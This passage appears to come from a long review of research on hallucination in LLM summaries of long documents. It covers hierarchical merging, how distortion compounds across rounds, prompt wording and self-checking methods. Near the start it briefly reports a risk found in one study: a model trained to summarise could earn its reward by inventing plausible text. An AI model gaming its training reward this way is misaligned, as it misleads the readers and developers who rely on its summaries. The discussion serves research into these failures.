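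Both procedures remain in use. *BookAsSumQA* (2025), for example, which tests summaries that focus on one aspect of a book, applies them with chunks of about 2,048 tokens. In *Don't Scroll Back* (2026), which deals with summarising conversations as they unfold, the prompt for the final merge requires the summary to keep all proper nouns, technical terms and factual details within a strict length limit, which is impossible if the source is long enough.

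*MaxIM* (2026) identifies another risk in training a model to keep a running summary. If training rewards a summary only for helping to predict a later answer, the model can earn the reward by inventing plausible text that tends to accompany that answer. The paper proposes adding a reward for mutual information between the new summary and its input, a measure of how strongly one depends on the other. But the input includes the old summary, so a new summary that repeats an old mistake could still earn this reward.

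### How distortions compound

Suppose that each round of summarising distorts a share r of the claims that pass through it. If later rounds never repair a distorted claim, and distorted claims are as likely to survive as sound ones, the share distorted after L rounds is

1 − (1 − r)ᴸ

With four rounds and 3 per cent distorted in each, this is 1 − 0.97⁴, or about 11.5 per cent. The table gives the results for other values:

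| Rounds | 1% distorted per round | 3% | 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.0% | 5.9% | 9.8% |
| 4 | 3.9% | 11.5% | 18.5% |
| 49 | 38.9% | 77.5% | 91.9% |

The last row is for a claim from the start of a 100,000-token text that a model summarises by incremental updating, in chunks of 2,048 tokens. The row probably overstates the distortion, because an update can leave most of the old summary unchanged, which would make the distortion per round much smaller. *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmentation as Synthesis* (2026) makes the same general argument about combining retrieved passages. If a model merges 64 passages into one by adding them one at a time, the earliest text can go through 63 rewrites, compared with at most six if it merges them in pairs.

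By this calculation, four rounds of merging make a summary more faithful only if a single pass over the whole text would distort more than 11.5 per cent of the claims. Fewer rounds lower that threshold. A model with a large context window could summarise the 400-page Tarnbridge report in ten chunks and then merge the ten summaries at once. With only two rounds, the threshold would be 5.9 per cent at the same rate of distortion per round, but that rate may rise as the chunks get longer.

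Omissions compound in the same way. If each round has an 80 per cent chance of keeping Adeyemi's warning about winter, the chance that it survives four rounds is 0.8⁴, or 41 per cent.

### Two experiments with opposite results

Wan and colleagues tested whether merging or updating would make GPT-4o treat all parts of its input equally well. For merging, the model summarised each document and then combined the summaries, either two at a time or all at once. They also tried calibration, where the model summarised the documents in different orders and combined the results. All these methods produced less faithful summaries than one plain prompt on all five collections.

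On three of the collections, incremental updating left some documents with no summary sentence matched to them. The model tended either to keep its existing summary, which favoured the first document, or to concentrate on the last one.

Yang and colleagues found the opposite with Llama 3.1 8B, where merging was the best of their four remedies for the late drop in faithfulness. These are the scores for each fifth of the summary, in per cent, with the average of the five added:

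| Method | First fifth | Second | Third | Fourth | Last | Drop (points) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary summary | 74 | 75 | 75 | 73 | 64 | 10.3 | 72.2 |
| Chunk summaries, then merging | 73 | 77 | 78 | 80 | 75 | 2.0 | 76.6 |
| Calculating only some attention weights | 77 | 78 | 78 | 71 | 69 | 7.0 | 74.6 |
| Llama trained to write long texts | 85 | 77 | 81 | 63 | 70 | 6.5 | 75.2 |
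| Context-aware decoding | 79 | 82 | 77 | 81 | 64 | 15.8 | 76.6 |

Merging raised the score of the last fifth by 11 points and the average by 4.4. The gain in the average is less certain, because the paper also reports higher scores for ordinary Llama summaries of Wikipedia text of the same length, which average 75 per cent, with 67 per cent in the last fifth. Compared with those scores, merging would have raised the average by only 1.6 points, but the last fifth by 8.

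The two experiments differed in several ways:

| | Wan and colleagues | Yang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 8B |
| Source | Sets averaging 800 to 7,600 words | Wikipedia text of about 5,200 words |
| Pieces | Whole documents or sections | Chunks of 2,048 tokens |
| Summary | 7 to 16 sentences on average | 1,400 to 1,750 words requested, about 830 written by ordinary Llama |
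| Scores compared | By position in the source | By position in the summary |

Summary length is a more likely reason for the disagreement than source length, which cannot explain it because the ranges overlap. GPT-4o had to write only a few sentences from a text that fitted easily into its context window, so dividing the work added rounds without making any step much easier. Llama had to write many hundreds of words, and its ordinary summaries got worse towards the end. With merging, it first summarised each chunk separately, so the material for the ending came from a new, shorter task.

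The difference between the models probably matters too. GPT-4o's plain summaries of research papers and news stories scored above 91 per cent, which left little room for merging to improve them. This cannot be the whole explanation, because its plain summaries of short scientific texts scored only 70 per cent and merging still made them worse. Those sets were the shortest, so length was unlikely to be the problem.

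The scoring in Wan and colleagues' experiment may also have disadvantaged merging, because their checker could reject true sentences that combined facts from two documents. If merging produces more of these sentences, its scores will be too low. Wan and colleagues plot the results without giving the numbers, so it is hard to judge whether this could explain the gap. They also say they did not tune the prompts rigorously.

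The first experiment is a good reason to use one plain prompt when a strong model has to write a short summary of a text that fits comfortably in its context window. The second supports merging when a small model has to write a long summary. Neither experiment used a source of 100,000 tokens, although researchers developed both procedures for sources of that length.

### Putting source passages back into the merge

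Ou and Lapata (2025), in *Context-Aware Hierarchical Merging for Long Document Summarization*, tested their method on 151 sets of US court documents, averaging about 156,000 tokens, and 194 recent books, averaging about 133,000. They gave the model passages from the source again when it merged summaries, so that it did not have to rely entirely on its own earlier text.

They tried three ways of choosing the passages:

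- **Extract:** a separate program picks out important sentences from each chunk.
- **Retrieve:** the software uses the chunk's summary as a search query and takes the passages that match it best.
- **Cite:** the model cites numbered passages as it writes the chunk's summary, and the software keeps those it cited most.

With each method, the passages either replaced the chunk summaries in the merge or accompanied them as supporting evidence. The choice of method affects which errors the passages can correct. Suppose the summary of a chapter in the Tarnbridge report mentions only that a trial closure increased the number of people on foot. A search based on that sentence will look for passages about pedestrian numbers and may miss the engineer's warning. Extraction does not depend on the summary's content, so it is more likely to restore details the summary left out.

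Ou and Lapata scored the results in two quite different ways. AlignScore compares a summary with the source. PRISMA compares it with a summary written by an expert and combines two shares:

PRISMA = 2PR / (P + R)

Here P is the share of the model's facts that the expert's summary supports, and R is the share of the expert's facts that the model's summary supports. A summary therefore loses marks for leaving out an important event, but also for including a true detail that the expert did not mention. Ou and Lapata also checked the individual claims in summaries of one novel, Lucy Score's *Things We Hide from the Light*. These are results for books with the larger model, Llama 3.1 70B:

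| Method | AlignScore | PRISMA | Claims correct in one novel (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single pass, text cut off at the limit | 57.9 | 35.2 | 60.0 |
| Ordinary merging | 57.8 | 42.2 | 59.1 |
| Extracted passages in place of summaries | 59.7 | 23.5 | 48.8 |
| Extracted passages alongside summaries | 58.5 | 45.6 | 72.7 |
| Cited passages in place of summaries | 78.4 | 21.8 | – |

Supplying passages alongside the summaries gave the highest PRISMA score and the most correct claims. Supplying passages alone gave higher AlignScores but much lower PRISMA scores. Ou and Lapata found that summaries made from passages alone tended to focus on casual dialogue and scene descriptions. A few long passages might cover one event in detail in the space that summaries would use to cover several. Allowing more passages into each merge helped the smaller 8B model somewhat, but its PRISMA score was still more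 than 10 points lower than with retrieved passages alongside summaries.

AlignScore did not predict the claim check results well. Extracted passages alone scored slightly higher than extracted passages with summaries on AlignScore, but 24 points lower on the claim check. AlignScore often drops when a summary paraphrases its source, so it may give higher scores to text that stays close to the original wording, even when the model has confused the events.

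The claim check covers only one book. The percentages for ordinary merging and for extracted passages alongside summaries are consistent with 13 and 16 correct claims out of 22 in each summary, and a difference of three claims could easily be chance. The improvement in PRISMA is better supported, because it comes from 194 books and the court documents also show a smaller improvement, from 48.2 to 49.7.

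These results also do not settle whether merging beats a single pass. Llama's context window holds 128,000 tokens, so the single pass left out the end of many sources. Ordinary merging scored seven points higher on PRISMA, which penalises missing events, and about the same on AlignScore, which does not. With the 8B model, ordinary merging had a lower AlignScore than the truncated single pass, by about five points on books and six on court documents. The clear benefit of merging was that it covered the text the single pass left out. A fairer comparison would use a current model with a million-token window, which could hold all of these sources in full.

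*SPD-RAG* (2026), a later system from other developers, assigns a separate AI agent to each document and uses Ou and Lapata's approach to merge what the agents report.

### Summaries as a map of the source

A summary does less damage if the reader can go from it to the original. In *TreeReader*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) built a reading program on this principle. It follows the headings of a scientific paper and has GPT-4o summarise each paragraph in two to five key points, totalling at most 70 words. The model then summarises each section from the key points of the parts within it. Readers see the summaries first and open the parts that interest them.

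The model must also quote the text that supports each key point, and readers can see the quotation by hovering over the end of the point. Software could check whether the quotation appears in the paper, but checking whether it supports the point would be harder. Higher in the tree, the model works from key points instead of the original paragraphs, so a reader may need to open several levels to reach the author's words.

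Five computer science researchers each read one paper in TreeReader and another in an ordinary PDF reader. On average, they reported that TreeReader made it easier to understand the paper and find information, with less mental effort. But they did not rate their own performance higher, and some had trouble finding specific details. The study also did not allow keyword search, which people normally use to find details in a PDF. Zhang and colleagues did not count hallucinations, so it is unclear whether links to the source led readers to catch any.

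Similar systems use a language model to navigate the text. ReadAgent, which Google researchers introduced in 2024, divides a text into pages and stores a short gist of each. The model reads the gists, selects the relevant pages, and receives them in full. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a more general version with several layers. The bottom layer holds the original text, each layer above summarises the one below, and a search starts at the top and goes down only as far as necessary.

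RAPTOR, also from 2024, builds its tree by grouping passages by meaning instead of order. It summarises each group, then groups and summarises the summaries. One summary can therefore combine passages from distant chapters, such as the one on page 30 about the designer of the Mill Street trial and the one on page 212 containing the warning. *DTCRS* (2026), a successor, first breaks the user's question into smaller questions and uses them as starting points for the groups.

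Most of the evidence for these systems concerns whether their answers are correct. *SPD-RAG* reports that RAPTOR raised accuracy by 20 points on QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about passages of around 5,000 tokens. That result compares RAPTOR using GPT-4 with the best earlier system, so the stronger model may account for part of the gain.

Answers can improve without any reduction in hallucinations in the tree's summaries. *DTCRS* says its summaries may contain slight hallucinations and cites earlier work suggesting that these barely affect the answers. That is plausible, because each question tests only a small part of the tree. Suppose the summary of the Mill Street chapter includes an invented cost of £40,000. If only one question in a hundred is about the cost, the error lowers accuracy by at most one percentage point, but anyone who reads the summary will see the false figure.

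Yager (2023), in *Domain-specific ChatBots for Science using Embeddings*, compared summaries with original text as input for a chatbot that answered questions about 176 scientific documents. Summarising reduced the collection from 6,157 passages to 707, so each prompt could cover more of it. But with only summaries, the chatbot occasionally misinterpreted results or misunderstood their context. Yager preferred the original text, and found it useful to supply both. He judged this from examples rather than by counting errors, and the models he used are now old. But Ou and Lapata's merging experiments, which used different tasks and models, also got good results when the model had the summaries and the original passages together.

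### What the summaries leave out

Wu and colleagues tested how much their book summaries retained by having another model use them to answer questions about the stories. The scores measured how many words an answer shared with the correct one. The model scored 18.5 with only the final summary and 21.0 with the longer set of summaries from one level below, so the last round of summarising had removed information that some of the questions needed. The questions came from Wikipedia plot summaries and mostly concerned main events, so the loss of minor details was probably greater.

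*Rate-distortion Assessment for Hierarchical Content Summarization* (2026) breaks each text into segments of no more than 200 words, arranges their content in levels from broad points down to details, and scores answers to questions from each level separately. Separate scores would make it easy to see when a summary kept all the main points but lost most of the details, which a single average would hide. One weakness is that GPT-5.2 builds the reference hierarchy and another model answers the questions, so mistakes by either could look like mistakes in the summary.

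A structured input can be as long as the text it organises. *Leveraging Hierarchical Organization for Medical Multi-document Summarization* (2025) compares ways of summarising claims from medical studies. In one version, the model receives a plain list of claims. In another, it receives the same claims under nested headings. In a third, it summarises the claims under each of the lowest headings, then combines those summaries level by level. This third version can lose claims before the final step. The first two give the model every claim, so any difference between their summaries comes from the headings.

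When the input has to be shorter, a template can preserve the kind of detail that merging tends to drop. Each chapter summary could have separate entries for the finding, the figures behind it and any reservations, so that the reservations do not compete with the main finding for space. For Mill Street, these might be "more people on foot", "14 per cent, over six weeks" and "dry spring; winter not covered". If a chapter contains no reservation, the model may invent one to fill the entry, so the template should allow "none stated". The software should keep a page reference beside all other entries.

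## Experiments that change the instructions

A template entry that allows "none stated" is a kind of instruction. Instructions are the easiest remedy to try, because the user only has to add a sentence or two to the prompt. The added text becomes part of the input from which the model computes each token, so it changes how likely each continuation is. It doesn't add a step that compares the summary with the source unless it leads the model to write out the comparison.

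Researchers have tested instructions that do six different things. Here is how each might look for the Tarnbridge report:

| What the instruction does | Example |
|---|---|
| Directs attention to part of the source | "Focus on the chapters in the middle of the report." |
| Demands accuracy | "Do not introduce any inaccuracies." |
| Permits the model to decline | "If the report does not give the cost, write 'not stated'." |
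| Names a topic | "Summarise what the report found about Mill Street." |
| Fixes the format or length | "Use the headings Aim, Method, Result and Reservations, in under 100 words." |
| Orders a self-check | "Compare each sentence of your summary with the report and correct any errors." |

Real prompts usually combine several of these, and a teacher's prompt for a class reading might include all six. If a combined prompt works, it is hard to know which part helped.

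### Telling the model where to look

GPT-4o often summarised the middle of its input less faithfully than the beginning and end. Wan and colleagues tried to correct this by adding one sentence to their usual prompt that told the model to focus on the top, middle or bottom documents. They tested the three versions on five collections.

The instruction "Focus on the documents in the middle" made summaries more faithful to the middle document for arXiv papers and for the sets of partly conflicting news stories. But for those news stories, telling the model to focus on the bottom documents improved faithfulness to the middle document even more. For PubMed papers, the best instruction for the middle document was to focus on the top.

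Wan and colleagues conclude that the "top" and "bottom" instructions improve faithfulness at the positions they name. But in the example they give, "focus on the top" raised the score for the last document in four of the five collections. This may be a writing error. If it isn't, the instruction helped at the wrong end of the input, and perhaps any extra sentence would have done the same. A control prompt with an irrelevant sentence added could have tested this.

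The scores also don't measure how much a summary says about each document. An instruction to focus on the middle might produce three sentences about the middle documents instead of one without changing the score. "The middle" is also vague in a 400-page report. Naming the chapter or subject would be clearer, provided that the report contains it.

### Asking for accuracy

Peters and Chin-Yee tested whether asking a model to be accurate stops it from overgeneralising. They collected 4,900 summaries from ten models, mostly of abstracts from science and medical journals, and looked for conclusions that were generic, in the present tense or phrased as advice. Their simple prompt only asked for a summary. A "systematic" prompt added "take a deep breath and work on this problem step by step", which had improved accuracy in an earlier study of other tasks. An "accuracy" prompt told the model "do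 not introduce any inaccuracies when summarizing".

The accuracy prompt nearly doubled the odds that a summary contained a generalised conclusion (odds ratio 1.90, 95 per cent interval 1.11 to 3.26). The systematic prompt had no significant effect overall. The table shows how many summaries out of 100 contained a generalised conclusion when the models summarised medical abstracts. Only 20 of the 100 abstracts contained one.

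| Summaries with a generalised conclusion | Simple prompt | Systematic prompt | Accuracy prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34 | 37 | 46 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50 | 50 | 56 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 75 | 80 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89 | 76 | 93 |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 68 | 87 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 39 | 24 |

The size of the effect varied widely between models. DeepSeek's odds rose almost eightfold, from 46:54 to 87:13, while GPT-4 Turbo's rose by about a quarter. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the exception and did slightly better with the accuracy prompt. Chance could not plausibly explain DeepSeek's increase, but with 100 summaries for each model and prompt, it could explain a difference of six or seven, so the results for GPT-4 Turbo and Claude are uncertain. Peters and Chin-Yee tested the newest of these models in March 2025, and later models may react differently.

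To explain the backfire, Peters and Chin-Yee compare it to what happens when people try not to think of a pink elephant and end up thinking about it. They stress that nobody has tested whether language models behave similarly. A simpler possible explanation is that the accuracy prompt led to longer summaries, which have more sentences in which to overgeneralise. The statistical analysis adjusts for temperature and repeated tests, but not for summary length.

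The prompt probably failed to help because a ban on inaccuracies doesn't clearly cover some of the changes that Peters and Chin-Yee marked. One was from "was associated" to "is associated" in a statement linking surgery to less cancer. Few readers would call that an inaccuracy, so the model has little reason to avoid it. An instruction such as "Report the results in the past tense and say who took part" would at least describe the problem. Peters and Chin-Yee recommend that developers automatically add a past-tense instruction to users' prompts, although they did not test one. They did find that the odds of a generalised conclusion were 76 per cent lower at a temperature of 0 than at 0.7, but many chat programs don't let users change the temperature.

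Summaries can avoid overgeneralising. For 100 medical articles, Peters and Chin-Yee also examined summaries written by experts for *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for doctors. These contained generalised conclusions about as often as the articles did, whereas the odds of a model's summary containing one were nearly five times the odds for an expert's. The experts were writing for other experts, and a university press office might have overgeneralised more.

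### Permission to say "not stated"

Ebrahimzadeh and Salili gave their quizzes on Balzac's novels with two prompts. The standard prompt told the model to give the most logical inference if the story did not state the answer, and did not let it decline to answer. The stricter prompt added that if the story neither stated nor implied the answer, the model should reply "Not mentioned in the text or story". It also prohibited inference beyond the text and ended with "Don't make it up."

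The results below are averages over all input lengths. Each cell gives the score with the standard prompt, then the score with the stricter prompt.

| | Stated facts found (%) | Correct inferences (%) | Faithfulness (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 98.4 → 98.0 | 98.5 → 98.9 | 86.5 → 87.0 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 99.4 → 98.7 | 93.6 → 94.0 | 86.7 → 91.2 |
| GPT-5 mini | 96.4 → 90.3 | 95.8 → 92.1 | 74.1 → 89.8 |
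| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 78.7 → 78.8 | 58.5 → 58.0 | 83.2 → 82.4 |

Ebrahimzadeh and Salili call the loss of correct answers a "safety tax", but only GPT-5 mini lost many. With the stricter prompt, it fabricated much less but missed more facts and inferences that the text supported. DeepSeek also fabricated less and lost almost no correct answers, while the other two models hardly changed.

The stricter prompt caused larger losses for GPT-5 mini when the input reached its limit. Faithfulness rose from 73 to 90 per cent, but the share of facts it found fell from 89 to 72 per cent, and correct inferences fell from 88 to 68 per cent. For a user who considers a missed fact as bad as an invented one, the prompt was no improvement at that length. Over all lengths combined it was worthwhile, raising faithfulness by almost 16 points while lowering the share of facts found by six.

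Ebrahimzadeh and Salili point out that a model that declined every question would score 100 per cent for faithfulness. GPT-5 mini came close to this when they clustered ten facts around the middle of a full-length input. It found six of the ten with the standard prompt and none with the stricter one, while its faithfulness rose from 80 to 100 per cent. These figures come from a single quiz with each prompt, so they are only an illustration.

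The stricter prompt permitted the model to decline, but it also prohibited inference beyond the text just after asking for logical inferences. Declining is the safest way for a model to satisfy both demands. Adding only "write 'not stated' if the story gives no answer" might lose fewer correct answers. Ebrahimzadeh and Salili expect that softer wording would recover some of the lost answers and allow more fabrication, but they tested only the strict version.

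They also tested question answering rather than summarisation. When summarising, a model given the same instruction might leave information out instead of hallucinating, and a faithfulness score would reflect the drop in hallucinations but not the omissions.

### When the source lacks what the prompt asks for

Belém and colleagues tested summarisation prompts that allowed models to decline. They gave five models sets of two to ten news articles or conversations, each about 750 words long, and asked for bullet points on a particular subtopic. In 250 cases, the subtopic fitted the documents' general theme but none of them discussed it. The researchers instructed the models to reply "No insights found" if nothing was relevant.

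When the models should have declined to write a summary, GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote one about 79 per cent of the time and GPT-4o up to 44 per cent. Llama 3.1 70B did best, but even on news articles it wrote one in almost three in ten cases. The models declined less often as the number of documents grew, especially when the documents were conversations.

Ten of these documents total only about 10,000 tokens, and ordinary summaries showed no consistent effect of length in that range. Content may matter more than length here, since ten documents on a theme are more likely than two to contain something close to the missing subtopic.

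Belém and colleagues report that when the documents did cover the subtopic, up to 45 per cent of the content in news summaries was hallucinated, and up to 75 per cent in summaries of conversations. These rates make the problem look much worse than it is, because the scoring program counted a bullet point as hallucinated if it matched nothing on a list of relevant points. When the researchers read more than 700 bullet points, they found that most of the errors were off the subtopic, repetitive or too general to be informative. Fabrications made up no more than 9 per cent of any model's errors on news. Under stricter definitions of hallucination, most of the rest would count as digression or vagueness.

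In another version, the prompt asked only for points that the documents shared. The summaries got shorter, but the error rate rose by about 10 percentage points for news and 4 for conversations. Some of the increase came from the scoring, which now counted a true point from a single document as an error. But the models also followed the instruction poorly, and these single-document points made up more than half of their errors on news.

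In *The use of large language models to enhance cancer clinical trial educational materials*, Gao, Varshney and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 write plain-language summaries of 11 clinical trial consent forms. The prompt asked for the elements that US regulations expect in such a form, including the risks and the alternatives to taking part. Four clinicians reviewed the summaries and found that errors tended to occur on topics the form did not describe. Gao and colleagues suggest that training models to be helpful leads them to follow the instruction even when the form does not cover the topic.

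The same problem arose when GPT-4 wrote 1,335 multiple-choice questions about 91 other forms. People who answered the questions from the forms nearly always agreed with GPT-4's answers. Gao and colleagues examined the 78 most disputed questions and found that the form did not clearly contain the information needed to answer 18 of them.

They also had GPT-4 extract the relevant passages before summarising them. This produced slightly fewer signs of error, but the clinicians preferred the direct summary in 27 of 44 comparisons. With only 11 forms, neither result is strong evidence.

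A long list of required topics in the prompt increases the risk of fabrication. If a document lacks three of the topics and the model has a 20 per cent chance of inventing content for each, independently, the chance of at least one fabrication is 1 − 0.8³, or about 49 per cent. It would be sensible to test a fixed list on a document known to lack some of the topics before using it on many others.

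Models can also invent values to fill in a form. In *Phare*, a set of safety tests, Le Jeune, Malézieux and colleagues (2025) asked models to use software tools, such as a restaurant search, when the user had left out a required detail. The models tended to make up the missing value. Leaving out a detail lowered accuracy more than any other change the researchers made to the requests.

### Asking for brevity

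A prompt can also contain a false assumption. The question "Why did the council make the closure permanent?" has no correct answer in the Tarnbridge report because the council had not yet decided whether to do so. The model should correct the assumption in its response.

Le Jeune and colleagues tested 17 models on misleading questions, some based on satirical news. One question was which country planned to send elite units to protect French institutions if a certain party won the elections. No country had such a plan, but one model named Italy and described a secret agreement. When the instructions included a request for a short answer, such as "Answer the question briefly", 11 of the 17 models were significantly worse at resisting misinformation. The largest drop in resistance was 20 per cent.

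Dora (2025), in *Good answers are not necessarily factual answers*, suggests that short answers leave too little room for a rebuttal. Dora works at Giskard, which developed Phare and sells testing for AI systems. Lack of room probably doesn't fully explain the effect, because "There is no such plan" takes only five words. Asking for a brief answer may also make the model more likely to write something that looks like an answer, such as the name of a country.

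Of the 17 models, 10 were also significantly worse at refuting false claims when users stated them confidently, with words such as "I firmly believe that", than when users asked whether the claims could be true. If a teacher or student includes an assumption about the reading in the prompt, the model may therefore repeat it as a finding.

These tests supplied no source text, so they provide little evidence about ordinary requests for a short summary, which have no false premise to correct. Brevity may even reduce hallucinations in such summaries, because a short summary makes fewer claims and stops before the late sentences, where errors are more common. Belém and colleagues cut finished summaries of two documents to their first five bullet points, which raised a combined score for accuracy and coverage by 0.4 to 2.5 points. The gain was small, but the result was better than when they had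 a model remove repetitive or off-topic points.

The likely cost is omission, since a reservation such as Adeyemi's is easy to drop from a 20-word summary.

### Repeated sentences, fixed headings and word overlap

Jaaouine and King (2025), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Zero-Shot Scientific Summarisation*, compared seven prompts, using six models and the abstracts of eight papers on yeast, for a total of 336 summaries. Some prompts changed the instruction. Others kept the simple instruction "Summarise:" but repeated one or two sentences of the abstract after it. A program chose "key" sentences by their similarity in meaning to the words "result", "method" and "conclusion", and picked random ones from the rest. The score is an average of six measures of how closely a summary matches the abstract in wording or meaning:

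| Prompt | Average score |
|---|---|
| "Summarise:" | 0.545 |
| "Write a concise abstract summarising this text:" | 0.505 |
| The same request, with five headings from Background to Conclusion | 0.576 |
| "Summarise:", with one key sentence repeated | 0.594 |
| "Summarise:", with one random sentence repeated | 0.646 |
| "Summarise:", with two key sentences repeated | 0.632 |
| "Summarise:", with two random sentences repeated | 0.680 |

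Repeating sentences raised the score, and repeating random sentences raised it more than repeating key ones. If repetition worked by drawing attention to important content, repeating key sentences should have helped more. Jaaouine and King also scored the summaries against the two key sentences alone. Repeating two random sentences still gave a higher score (0.502) than repeating the key sentences (0.411).

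More likely, the extra sentences led the models to copy more or write more. The abstracts were 119 to 228 words long, and the models could write up to 300 tokens, enough to reproduce nearly any of them in full. A complete copy would get a perfect score even though it would not be a summary.

Such scores probably do not measure hallucination. One simple measure of overlap is the share of the source's words that reappear in the summary. One sentence in the Tarnbridge report reads "Counters at both ends of the street recorded 14 per cent more pedestrians than in the same weeks of 2018". A summary that copies this sentence but changes "more" to "fewer" keeps 19 of the 20 words, so it scores 95 per cent even though it is false. The summary "Footfall rose by about a seventh" is true but scores zero. Measures that compare meaning would give the second summary some credit, but they may still rate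 the first one highly because so much of its wording matches the source.

The low score for the "concise" prompt has the same weakness, because a shorter summary will share less with the abstract even if it is entirely accurate. The five headings made no significant difference by the study's stricter standard. Jaaouine and King describe their scores as a proxy for hallucination and acknowledge that nobody checked the summaries by hand. Someone would have to read the 336 summaries to find out which prompt produced the fewest false statements. The sources are short enough that this would not take long.

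### Asking the model to check its own work

George and Stuhlmüller (2023), in *Factored Verification*, tested self-correction on a task much like a student's literature review. A model received a question and the abstracts of eight papers, and wrote a summary that cited them. GPT-4 judged its own summaries and detected an average of 1.55 hallucinations in each. When it was asked to criticise the whole summary and revise it, the average rose to 2.13.

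The request was for "VERY harsh long and detailed" feedback, however good the summary was, and this wording may have contributed. A model that has to write a long list of faults may invent some of them, then change correct sentences to fix them.

George and Stuhlmüller had more success with a method that checks one sentence at a time:

1. Take one sentence of the summary, together with only the abstracts it cites.
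2. Ask the model to criticise the sentence and decide whether those abstracts support it.
3. Do the same for every other sentence that has a citation.
4. Give the model the criticisms of the unsupported sentences, and ask it to correct those and leave everything else alone.

With GPT-4 in every role, this reduced the average from 1.55 to 0.51. Some of the errors it caught were subtle. One summary stated that Propper (2002) had found shorter waiting times for the patients of family doctors in a particular funding scheme, but according to the abstract, the study had only investigated whether this was so. The model had made up a finding because the question required one and the abstract did not contain any.

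However, the size of the improvement depended on which model judged the result. ChatGPT here means GPT-3.5, and the critic is the model that checked the sentences:

| Summary by | Critic | Judge | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | GPT-4 | GPT-4 | 1.55 | 0.51 | −67% |
| GPT-4 | ChatGPT | ChatGPT | 0.84 | 0.37 | −56% |
| ChatGPT | GPT-4 | GPT-4 | 0.89 | 0.45 | −49% |
| ChatGPT | ChatGPT | ChatGPT | 0.97 | 0.66 | −32% |
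| GPT-4 | ChatGPT | GPT-4 | 1.55 | 1.19 | −23% |
| ChatGPT | GPT-4 | ChatGPT | 0.97 | 0.85 | −12% |
| ChatGPT | ChatGPT | GPT-4 | 0.89 | 0.98 | +10% |

When the same model was both critic and judge, detected hallucinations fell by 32 to 67 per cent. With different models in the two roles, they fell by at most 23 per cent, and in one case rose. A revision that passes the critic will tend to pass a judge that makes the same mistakes. George and Stuhlmüller reduced this problem in their main results for GPT-4 and ChatGPT by averaging over several combinations, but the drop from 1.55 to 0.51 comes from the most favourable combination.

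The researchers also read about 100 of GPT-4's verdicts. They agreed every time it judged a claim to be supported, but only 66 per cent of the time when it judged one to be unsupported. About a third of the "unsupported" verdicts were therefore wrong, so the final step may have changed some sentences that were already right.

Checking each claim in a separate prompt helped ChatGPT more than GPT-4, the stronger model. In a test with 4,000 summaries, ChatGPT identified which ones contained a hallucination 63.3 per cent accurately when it listed and checked all the claims in one response, and 71.2 per cent accurately when each claim had its own prompt. GPT-4 scored 75.5 per cent with step-by-step reasoning in a single prompt and 76.2 per cent with separate prompts. Current reasoning models often review a draft without being asked, so telling them to may add little, but a separate check could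 still catch errors they missed while writing.

The method also relies on citations, which the software uses to select the abstracts it supplies with each sentence. For a 400-page report, the summary would need page numbers, and a wrong page number could make a true sentence look unsupported. Checking each sentence against the whole report would avoid that, but a 30-sentence summary would require 30 passes through all 400 pages.

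## Tools in use with course readings and patient records

In ordinary use, students and doctors write their own prompts, often in a hurry, or rely on instructions that a teacher or developer has built into the software. Studies of tools in use reveal habits that laboratory tests of prompt wording miss. However, few of these studies count the errors in the output, and hardly any relate those errors to the length of the source.

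### A proposed trial of a reading companion

*LLMs as Academic Reading Companions* (Chen and Leitch, 2024) describes a planned trial with 60 students on two interaction design courses at the University of Maryland. Half, chosen at random, would work through difficult readings with Claude, and the other half without it. All the students would rate their own comprehension and engagement before, during and after the study.

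Chen and Leitch report "tangible improvements in reading comprehension and engagement" in their abstract, but they only predict these improvements in their description of the study, and the paper contains no data. It describes how someone might test a reading companion but provides no evidence that one works.

The plan includes no measure of hallucination or text length. This is a serious gap because students would rate their own comprehension. A student who reads in a fluent summary that the Tarnbridge trial proved people will walk in winter may feel more confident about the report than one who has struggled through Adeyemi's reservations. Under the plan, researchers would collect the students' conversations with Claude, so they could compare its answers with the readings.

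The sample may also be too small. Chen and Leitch calculate that 52 students would give an 80 per cent chance of detecting a moderate effect. A moderate effect usually means half a standard deviation, and a simple comparison of two groups would need about 128 students for the same chance of detecting it. Adjusting for the first survey would reduce that number, but it would fall to 52 only if students' first ratings strongly predicted their last.

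### Teaching students to write prompts

Fu, Wester and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Regulated Reading with AI Support*, followed 15 undergraduates on an introductory AI course for eight weeks. The students used chatbots of their choice to help with the assigned readings, most of them 5 to 20 pages long. They had to send at least three prompts per reading and hand in the whole conversation. The study collected 838 prompts from 239 reading sessions.

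In the first week, the instructor taught a checklist called CO-STAR, which covers context, objective, style, tone, audience and response format. In interviews and written reflections, students said that careful prompts got better answers. Yet only 35 of the 822 prompts the researchers could classify (4.3 per cent) used anything from the checklist beyond a basic objective such as "summarize this paper", and seven of the 15 students never went beyond one. Prompts averaged 16 words, and 72 per cent of sessions ended after the required three prompts.

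There was no comparison class, so the lesson may have raised the figure from something even lower. But the students' habits hardly changed over the eight weeks, even though the readings covered the risks of depending on AI. Students mostly explained their behaviour by saying they needed to save time, and another lesson on prompting would not change that need.

Even perfect use of the CO-STAR checklist might not have reduced hallucinations. Most of it concerns how an answer is presented, such as its tone, format and audience, and it includes no instruction to use only the reading or to say when the reading has no answer.

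In 52 of the prompts, students asked where or whether the text discussed something, as in "Does the reading mention ... ?" When the reading doesn't mention it, the question resembles one of Roig's trap questions, and a student who hasn't opened the text can't recognise an invented answer. Students also asked about unfamiliar words they had seen only in the chatbot's summary. Fu and colleagues call this reading "through" AI instead of with it. If the summary contains an invented claim, the student's next question may repeat it as fact.

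One student avoided some of this risk by skimming each reading first, to know enough to check the answers. Another complained that AI tends to lose important information when it shortens a text. These remarks are the study's only evidence about accuracy, because the researchers classified the students' prompts and did not compare the chatbots' answers with the readings.

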